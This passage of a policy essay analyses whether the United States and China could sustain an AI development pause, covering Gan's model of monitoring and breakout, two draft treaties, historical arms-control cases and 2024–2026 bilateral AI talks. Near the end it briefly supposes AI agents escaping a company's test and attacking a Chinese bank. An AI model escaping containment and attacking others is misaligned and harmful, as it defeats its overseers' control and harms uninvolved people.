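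During the pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, one that cheats after a year of compliance needs 8.6 months, and one that cheats after two years needs 5.7. The leader therefore has less and less time to respond to cheating even though its lead appears unchanged, whereas the states in Powell's examples can see power shifting.

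Gan next assigns values to the possible outcomes. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control of advanced AI is worth another 4. Each country expects half of that control if both pause or both advance. Catastrophe, which is worth 0, has a probability of 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both advance. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

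| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Monitoring can change this, because a country that discovers a breakout in time will restart its own programme, preferring 1.0 to 0.6, and the cheat then gets only 1.0 too. A country tempted to cheat must therefore compare a certain 2.5 from keeping the agreement with a gamble that yields 3.2 if it is not discovered in time and 1.0 if it is. The two are equally good when the chance of discovery is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

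If monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month during a breakout, the chance of a discovery within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 percent when *mw* is 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Since a pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Even at that maximum, monitoring can deter a breakout only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length when the pause has lasted 18.9 months. From then on, adequate monitoring would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause adds. Racing is also possible before then, because a country that expects the other to cheat does best to cheat too.

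These inputs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last until month 31.8 of a planned 36, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the limit would fall to month 10.9. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend the limit to month 25.5, because it would make the pause safer and therefore more valuable.

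The standard of deterrence is also low. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would still escape detection 68 percent of the time, and the country refrains only because it wouldn't gain on average. A government afraid of a rival's superintelligence would hardly be satisfied with that. By the same formula, cutting a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to buy.

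However, the payoffs might overstate what a successful breakout achieves. In Gan's simulation, a follower that overtakes the paused leader has nobody left to learn from, and the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. The payoffs make sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it to attack.

Greater danger always made a deal more valuable in the simple bargain between a leader and a follower, but it can also make the agreement harder to enforce. The payoffs use a 40 percent risk, while Gan's simulation gives 80 percent for a full race. At the higher figure, the leader would rather keep waiting than punish a breakout by starting a race that would probably end in catastrophe, so the follower has no reason to fear its response. The leader's threat to race would become credible only after 6.1 months of safety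 research had made a race safe enough. An agreement could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### Why inequality can help and harm

A follower's disadvantage can make an agreement with the leader easier or harder to keep. If the follower has little compute, it catches up slowly and the leader has plenty of time to respond. But if the follower also expects to lose most of a race, it has less to gain from keeping the agreement and more reason to gamble. Gan varies these two kinds of inequality separately.

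| Situation | Response window at the start (months) | Window needed (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress, and each side expects half of control | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% | 9.1 | 6.89 | 8.0 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% | 7.6 | 6.89 | 2.5 |
| Equal compute and no diffusion, but still a six-month lag | 4.4 | 6.89 | Never |
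| Leader expects 45% of control in a race | 12.0 | 5.39 | 25.7 |
| Leader expects 55% | 12.0 | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| Leader expects 60% | 12.0 | 11.15 | 2.9 |

In all three rows, the follower starts as far behind as in the baseline. When diffusion supplies 61 or 41 percent, it at first advances as fast as in the baseline, and with equal compute and no diffusion, it advances faster. In each case it relies more on its own research, which grows with its compute and doesn't fade as it catches up. The leader's window is therefore shorter from the start and shrinks faster.

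The baseline may be too optimistic about China in this respect. In the model, quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so the baseline follower does as much research as a country with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. The row in which diffusion supplies 41 percent corresponds to about 18 percent of the leader's compute. Rough 2025 data on AI supercomputers put China at about a fifth of the American level. A developer can't use all its chips for research, but on this comparison China is closer to the row that ends at month 2.5 than to the baseline.

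The last rows show the effect of unequal prospects. If the leader expects 60 percent of control, the follower gets 2.14 from a pause and 0.76 from a race, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. The follower then has more to gain from cheating and less to lose, and it will also pay less for monitoring. The window needed rises to 11.15 months, and the agreement can hold only until month 2.9. A larger American lead could therefore both lengthen the response window and strengthen China's temptation to cheat. Gan's model doesn't link the two effects, so we can't use it to determine which would be stronger.

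The leader could counter the second effect by compensating the follower. Gan doesn't calculate this, but the formulas imply that if the leader expects 60 percent of control and transfers 0.12 to a follower that complies, the agreement can hold until about month 11. Both countries would then gain 1.5 from the pause, not counting the cost of monitoring. A concession can therefore make an agreement both more attractive to sign and more durable, if the leader can withhold it from a follower that cheats.

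The model is least reliable on cheating by the leader. Gan calculates how long the leader has to respond to a breakout by the follower, but assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the limit can move from month 18.9 to month 12.4. The follower has good reason to examine this assumption closely, since the leader starts a breakout from the stronger position.

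Gan's monitoring cost counts only resources, so it also leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, which is exposure to spying and attack. In the baseline, the agreement can't begin if the monitoring cost is above 47*m*. If this exposure raised each country's monitoring cost by 75 percent, that would be enough to rule the agreement out. The real effect would differ between the two countries because they have different secrets to protect.

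### Two designs for a treaty

Two recent proposals address these problems with very different rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body below it. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

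Finke also starts from a cap on training compute, but concentrates on how the cap should end. He assumes China and the members of NATO sign. The agreement would run for five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

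Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, but the United States would keep part of that lead. Both countries could go on using the models they already have, and the best American ones are far above the ceiling. The American model Grok 3 took about 350 times as much computation as the draft would allow, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times as much. A Chinese developer could not lawfully catch up by repeating a training run the size of Grok 3's, and the research restrictions would block much of the progress that might make smaller runs sufficient. The United States would lose the right to train better models, but China would still face something close to the frozen gap that a follower has reason to fear.

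China would get equal authority in return. It could refuse to approve an American training run, and it could keep the ceiling in place after Washington had decided that AI was safe, because the Council can't change anything without consensus. This would give the follower power over the leader that it could not get by competing. American negotiators would surely ask how they could regain their freedom to develop AI if Beijing preferred the pause.

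Under Finke's rules, disagreement has the opposite effect, because a leader that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. This makes it easier for the leader to join, and the follower at least knows that the cap won't bind it forever. But the follower has no assurance that the gap will be smaller when the cap ends. The cap doesn't stop improvements in data and algorithms, so the side with better researchers could pull further ahead while it lasts. Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed term to end would spend the remaining time preparing. If both countries have been adding chips throughout the five years, the end of the term would be dangerous.

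The notice period raises a similar problem. Finke bases it on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. He wants the parties to have time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement suddenly acquires the chips to compete. But a leader with the seven-month lead he assumes could use the same clause to leave on four months' notice and resume development before the follower caught up. Finke would drop the clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

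Neither design fully prevents the response window from shrinking. Scher and colleagues would move nearly all large groups of AI chips into monitored facilities but let the chips keep running so that people could use existing AI. They acknowledge that a state that openly broke the agreement might then need little time to build superintelligence. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more, but people would lose many useful services.

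Their draft also requires developers to show inspectors all the code and data for a monitored training run. The inspectors could not take any of it away, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might still leak sensitive information. They hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually reduce the need for visits. Until then, the leading state would have to accept the exposure that worries Coe and Vaynman.

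Enforcement is weakest against the two strongest members. The draft treaty provides for diplomatic pressure and sanctions, followed if necessary by action to disrupt a dangerous project. These measures might work against a small state. If the United States or China broke the rules, only the other could respond on the same scale, and its main threat would be to resume its own programme. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mostly to protect their reputations. He notes that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with others, which he considers uncertain.

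Both proposals treat outsiders mainly as a risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that without worldwide enforcement, a US–China agreement would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. Under their draft, only parties could own AI chips, apart from small amounts, or the factories that make them. Other countries would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and could face sanctions for refusing. Those that joined would sit on the Council only if it admitted them. For Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, the draft suggests an arrangement like the one that lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

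In Finke's version, every NATO member would have a say over the conditions for raising the cap, though he suggests that the parties could name a smaller group whose consent would be enough. India, Japan and South Korea are not in NATO, so his scenario could exclude them, even though American chip production depends on Japanese and South Korean suppliers. If such countries joined either agreement in exchange for access to AI, they would face Powell's problem as the weaker side. Once they had given up the means to build their own systems, they would have little left to bargain with, and the United States and China could offer them less.

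## What earlier arms control shows about unequal powers

Rivals have seldom agreed to limit what they build. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. The count includes demilitarised zones and treaties that victors imposed on defeated enemies, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so the number of deals between rivals who could both have refused is smaller. Coe and Vaynman note that most agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. They suspect that satellites and electronic eavesdropping helped by letting states check on each other without inspectors.

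These figures leave out failed talks, so we can't use them to estimate how often attempts succeed. They do suggest that states don't need equal power to reach an agreement, since Vaynman finds agreements between very unequal enemies as well as evenly matched ones. Four well-documented attempts show in more detail how inequality affected the terms.

### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, Britain still had the largest navy, but the United States had the money and shipyards to overtake it. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its fleet to keep up. In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. The treaty of February 1922 limited the United States and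 Britain to 525,000 tons each of these ships and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. American codebreakers were reading its delegation's cables, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would give way if he held firm. But in return Japan got an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) treats this as a deal that gave each side a different advantage. The United States kept more battleships, while Japan became much more secure in Northeast Asia, where an American fleet would have had to fight far from any strong base.

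The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress didn't want to pay for it and had voted by large majorities for naval talks. Hughes offered to give up 30 ships, but his government might never have finished many of them, so the American concession was smaller than the number suggests. In exchange, he obtained limits on two navies that he could not otherwise have restrained.

The powers needed no inspectors for battleships, because these took years to build and spies could easily see them. But according to Coe and Vaynman, the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended and military use began.

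The battleship limits held until the mid-1930s. The powers competed in cruisers instead, until a 1930 treaty restricted those too. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, though in 1947 it still had fewer than 20. American officials did not know how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

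*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the American offer developed. In March 1946 a State Department group proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the raw materials for bombs and run every dangerous activity. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the system collapsed. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, made it much tougher. He wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step and swift punishment for violators, with no veto. The United States would give up its bombs only later.

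The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come first instead. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States still had bombs and could abandon the process without losing much. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without a reliable way to check whether the Soviet programme had stopped. The veto got far more attention than it deserved. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it probably had no strategic value, because the only real penalty for a great power that broke the agreement would have been the threat of war.

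In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed the plan. The parties never signed a treaty. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the LessWrong forum, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority the Americans had first imagined.

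### The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968

By 1964, Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons, and Washington expected many more countries to follow. The United States and the Soviet Union now shared an interest in stopping them. In August 1967 they presented identical draft treaties at disarmament talks in Geneva.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) openly gives its members unequal duties. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them but not pass them on. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear facilities. In exchange, the treaty offers them cooperation on civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear states to negotiate towards disarmament. That promise has no timeline, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out.

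The weaker states wanted firmer commitments than they got, but they did improve the text. The 1967 drafts had no binding article on disarmament and would have made the treaty permanent. The final version had such an article and an initial term of 25 years, which would give the weaker states another chance to bargain. They could use that chance only once, because in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

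Some accounts explain the NPT as a bargain that most states found worthwhile, and others as a cartel that the superpowers forced on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty needed both the bargain and the cartel. Some governments would not have given up nuclear weapons for any reward, so the superpowers had to coerce them. But coercion takes a lot of resources, and the superpowers could manage it only because most countries complied willingly. The superpowers colluded because the first countries to get the bomb after them had disrupted their alliances. The United States later put heavy pressure on two of its own partners, South Korea and Taiwan, to stop their weapons programmes.

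Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out of the treaty or broke its rules. Unlike earlier studies, they conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. This effect is hard to confirm because countries that never wanted a bomb had the least reason to stay out.

The weaker states have mostly kept their part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, but only four besides the original five have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The strong states have done less to keep their promise to pursue disarmament. The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals deeply since the Cold War, but none of the five has given up its weapons. No nuclear-armed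 state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons that 122 states adopted in 2017.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty of 1972

In 1964 President Johnson proposed a freeze on the two superpowers' strategic missiles and bombers. The United States had several times as many long-range missiles at the time, and the Soviet Union refused. Eight years later the two countries signed a pair of agreements known as SALT I. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers and was ahead in some categories.

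A 1972 agreement froze the number of Soviet and American missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The United States accepted the smaller number partly because it had more bombers and was fitting its missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. The agreement limited neither bombers nor warheads. Both sides largely observed it, even after it expired in 1977.

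The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited missiles designed to shoot down other missiles. In Maurer's account, the Nixon administration originally planned twelve defensive sites. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy David Packard thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better system than the Soviets could build. But in August 1969 the Senate split evenly on the first phase, and the vice president cast the deciding vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not fund the full system soon, so they began to support a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to whatever defenses Congress allowed the United States.

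In April 1970 American negotiators proposed very low limits on missile defenses, and the Soviets immediately accepted the idea. When Congress then seemed willing to pay for more sites, Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Pentagon insisted on four American sites for every Soviet one. The Soviets held out for equality, and Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger concluded that the Soviets would accept nothing else. The treaty gave each side two sites, later reduced to one.

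The Pentagon instead got concessions that were less visible. The treaty permitted some testing and research into new kinds of defence, and let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Soviet negotiators had argued that the withdrawal clause was unnecessary. In the late 1990s Russia refused to relax the treaty so that the United States could deploy more defences, and in December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave.

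### Monopoly, parity and advantage

The evidence is mixed on all three lessons that people often draw from this history: that a monopoly prevents agreement, that parity permits it, and that leading states sign to preserve an advantage.

The United States changed its offer on international control of the bomb while its monopoly stayed the same, so the failure of the Baruch Plan does not prove that a monopoly prevents agreement. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in 1945, took a hard line until he realised that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. The proposal he took to Moscow in December 1945 would have let the parties start a later stage before completing an earlier one. Baruch's terms six months later were much stricter. Relations were also deteriorating for other reasons, and by mid-1946 both countries were using the talks largely for propaganda. Zaidi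 and Dafoe therefore call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes could each have been enough to produce it.

The more important obstacle may have been that the Soviet Union could end the US nuclear monopoly with its own bomb programme. It had little reason to accept a deal that would stop that programme while the United States was still armed. Most states that signed the NPT were even further behind the superpowers, but they had no comparable programme to give up. So a monopoly seems to be a serious obstacle mainly when the other side expects to break it soon.

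The Soviet Union rejected a freeze in 1964 but accepted one in 1972, which is the best evidence that parity permits agreement. But Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which by 1972 could count missile launchers reliably. Parity and better satellites arrived in the same years, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more. Near-parity does seem to have affected the terms, because the Soviet Union insisted on equal numbers of defensive sites and was now strong enough to refuse anything less. Parity isn't necessary for agreement, however, since Japan accepted three fifths of the American tonnage in 1922 and the NPT's members accepted permanent inequality.

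The idea that leaders sign agreements to preserve an advantage has better documentary support. In a memo of May 1969, Kissinger wrote that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Maurer's *Competitive arms control* (2022) argues that one of American leaders' main aims in the SALT talks was to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was stronger. The launcher freeze fits this argument well, because it did not limit the number of warheads while the United States was adding more.

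The claim is difficult to disprove, though, because unequal terms count as an immediate advantage and equal terms can count as a later one. The documents also show what Laird and Packard wanted, but the two men lost the argument over numbers. Maurer's own conclusion is broader. He thinks the ABM Treaty lasted because it also satisfied officials who considered missile defences dangerous in anyone's hands and, later, people who wanted nuclear disarmament.

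The INF Treaty of 1987 is a possible counterexample. The Soviet Union had more of the banned missiles and destroyed 1,846 of them, while the United States destroyed 846. But the American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory, and the Soviet ones could not reach the United States, so Moscow may have gained more security than one would expect from these numbers.

Some critics believe the stronger side gets the worse deal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, draws on Colin Gray's *House of Cards* (1992) to argue that hostile states won't limit the weapons they need most. It complains that Washington hesitates to confront violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar in Siberia in violation of the ABM Treaty. The Reagan administration stayed in the treaty,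 which fits this argument, but it also protested publicly, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989.

### What carries over to AI

| Case | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | A leader gives up capacity more easily if its legislature won't let it use that capacity; a weaker state may accept a lower limit in return for security elsewhere | Rivals could count battleships from a distance, and governments paid for them |
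| Baruch Plan | Each side wants the other to open up or disarm first; a follower that is catching up has reason to refuse a freeze | The American government owned the whole arsenal, and everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Two rivals can share an interest in keeping a technology from others, and can combine rewards with pressure | Bomb material is scarce and hard to make, while anyone can copy a published model |
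| SALT I and the ABM Treaty | Negotiators can agree on a cap by leaving research and other kinds of competition open | Each side could already destroy the other, so a small change in numbers mattered little |

Congress helped produce both the Washington treaty and the ABM Treaty by threatening to withhold money. It has much less of this power over AI, because private companies pay for the data centres. An American president could still trade away capacity that the country was unlikely to use, but only if Congress, the courts or the public had first made it hard for companies to build. As long as companies are free to expand, a cap would require the leading country to give up much more than Hughes's offer did.

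The American lead in atomic weapons in 1946 was about four years, and the Soviet Union still preferred to catch up. China is only months behind in AI, so a freeze that kept it in second place would appeal to it even less, unless it greatly feared the technology. The most useful idea from that period is the proposal to distribute atomic plants among several countries. An AI agreement could likewise place the largest data centres where neither side could seize most of them if the agreement broke down.

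Cold War negotiations were also much slower than AI development. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the book project If Anyone Builds It, cites START as a precedent. The superpowers signed that nuclear arms reduction treaty in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiations.

Zaidi and Dafoe point to a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that matters particularly for the parity claim. Once a state can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its power, so it can accept equality. AI has no obvious level beyond which more capability stops being useful. Two states with equally good systems might therefore keep racing, and parity would do less to help them agree than it did in 1972.

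*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The four cases are consistent with this. The naval powers could turn from battleships to cruisers, and the superpowers could rely on retaliation instead of missile defence. If nothing can replace advanced AI, a verified limit between the United States and China would be unprecedented.

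According to the same article, a non-proliferation regime combined with rules on use is the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent, but it may work less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Judging by the NPT, the leading states would probably enforce the restrictions on others more faithfully than they kept their own promises, and the others could do little about it once the restrictions were permanent.

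ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, takes a more hopeful view of the Cold War in *Cold War to Code War*, reading SALT as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate on existential issues. Maurer's account is consistent with this but suggests looking closely at what an AI agreement leaves out. A cap on training compute, for example, would leave research on algorithms open, and China would have to ask whether Washington expected to win the competition in that research.

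### What four cases can't settle

Too many things differed between these negotiations to isolate the effect of power. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains the success and failure of arms control by how desirable and feasible a limit is. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible or destabilising it seems. Battleships and nuclear weapons differ in all these respects.

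Vaynman argues that rivals become more willing to try an agreement, with strong monitoring, when political upheaval makes them less certain that the other side will cheat. This explanation doesn't depend on the balance of power. In 1987 the Americans weren't sure what the new leaders in Moscow intended, and Gorbachev's advisers were trying to interpret Reagan's troubles at home. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the INF Treaty possible. If she is right, a change of government in Washington or Beijing could matter more for an AI agreement than whether one side's lead grows or shrinks by a few months.

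Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is effectively a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend paying more attention to how officials formed their beliefs and strategies than to the final result. Even this is difficult to study on the Soviet side, because historians have much less material.

The Washington treaty is enough to disprove the idea that unequal rivals never accept limits. But four cases are too few to show how often inequality prevents an agreement, especially since all of them are famous and three ended in a treaty. The United States was also the strongest power, or one of the two strongest, in every case, so any pattern in how leading states behaved may just be a pattern in how the United States behaved. That is a bigger problem for a general theory of leading states than for a forecast about AI, in which the United States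 is the leader again.

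## What the United States and China have conceded to each other

In the naval and nuclear treaties, the stronger state gave up ships, launchers or missiles that historians can count, but the AI agreements between the United States and China contain no countable concessions. Between May 2024 and November 2026, the two governments agreed to talk, to keep people in charge of some military decisions and to warn each other about accidents. Over the same period, they also bargained over tariffs, chips and minerals. If either side made a concession in return for the other's caution about AI, it should appear in those deals.

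### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) reports that they discussed the risks of AI, global governance and other matters of mutual concern. The Americans also objected to China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

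Sun, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks Geneva made AI a standing item in talks between the two governments. That seems overstated, because they held no other official session on AI for two years. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, Xiao (2026), also of Tsinghua, treats the gap as a reason to move quickly now. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) partly blame who attended, and want both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts. Better delegations might have understood each other's tests and failures, but they could hardly have settled the dispute over chips.

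In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the affirmation. The United States had already adopted this policy in its 2022 review of nuclear forces, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise. The United States therefore conceded nothing in Lima. China made a public promise it had not made before, but it probably did not change its plans, since few governments would want a machine to start a nuclear war, whatever the balance of power. Neither side can verify that the other is keeping the promise, because neither can inspect the software in the other's command system.

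### The September texts

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo called the two countries the "two leading AI powers", a description that would benefit a state that is behind.

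Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Bessent wanted more transparency between "the number one and the number two AI powers".

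After the summit, each government published a list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one. Both passages have three sentences. The first sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, the second gives a date for the next exchange, and the third provides for a channel to communicate about incidents. The wording is so similar that the two delegations must have negotiated it together.

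The most visible difference is the name for AI. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred term, and said that the two leaders had agreed to use it. China's list uses "AI" throughout. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that the Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", which politely accepts the American use of the term without committing China to it.

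The dates also differ slightly, with the White House promising the next exchange "by" November and China promising it "in" November. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange because, by China's count, there had already been one. In a statement reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the Chinese commerce ministry said that Bessent and He lead the dialogue and had held its first session during the September talks. It also placed the dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. This is a big change from Geneva, and it means the officials negotiating over AI accidents are also negotiating over tariffs.

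Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, the public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

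The September texts specify no equipment for the channel and create no duty to notify. Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone," but Washington and Moscow committed to more. Their 1963 hotline agreement specified the equipment and the route of the cable, and a second agreement, in 1971, required each superpower to notify the other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

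A crisis line is useful only if both sides are willing to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries promised in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, so they evidently still consider this a problem.

Each government may also doubt what the other says through the channel. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and attack a Chinese bank. Washington could use the channel to explain that this was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. To be convincing, Washington would have to hand over something it would rather keep, such as records of what the agents did and how the company tested them. Without such disclosures, the channel doesn't require either government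 to give up much, and neither has promised to make them.

### Shenzhen and the missing text

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. An exchange of testing practice would go beyond anything in the September texts, but neither country had yet committed to it.

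Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. Neither government included it in a written statement, so its meaning depends on Bessent's words, and he gave three versions: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

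A general who orders an offensive and then lets drones choose their own targets would break the first of these promises but keep the third. An army would have to change its plans to keep the first, but could keep the third by doing little more than its commanders do anyway. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that Bessent did not think the agreement would affect the competition for AI supremacy, which suggests that the two countries agreed to one of the weaker promises.

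China's account is different again. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. In this account Xi makes a proposal, and it isn't specifically about the military. He had used nearly the same words at the White House in September. Both accounts could be accurate, because leaders discuss more than their governments publish. But if Beijing later denies having accepted a limit on military AI, Washington will have no text to show.

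Trump was vaguer than Bessent. He announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference and told a Fox News reporter that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, first published by The Epoch Times), but he did not describe any of the guardrails.

The November session of the dialogue may not have taken place. EconoTimes still listed it as due on 17 November, and reports of the Shenzhen meeting two days later mention only the leaders' conversation. There are no later records so far. The two presidents planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026.

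| Commitment | Level | Cost to the United States | Cost to China | Verification | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024: officials exchange views on AI | Below a shared principle | Officials' time | Officials' time | None needed | Both presidents agreed on talks in 2023 |
| Lima, November 2024: people control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Shared principle | None; already its policy | A new public promise, probably no change in practice | None | The United States |
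| Beijing, May 2026: hold government talks on AI | Below a shared principle | Officials' time, and some recognition of China as a peer | Officials' time | None needed | Neither side has said |
| Washington, September 2026: dialogue and incident channel | Incident channel | Staff, and embarrassment if it reports a failure | The same | None | The United States proposed the channel |
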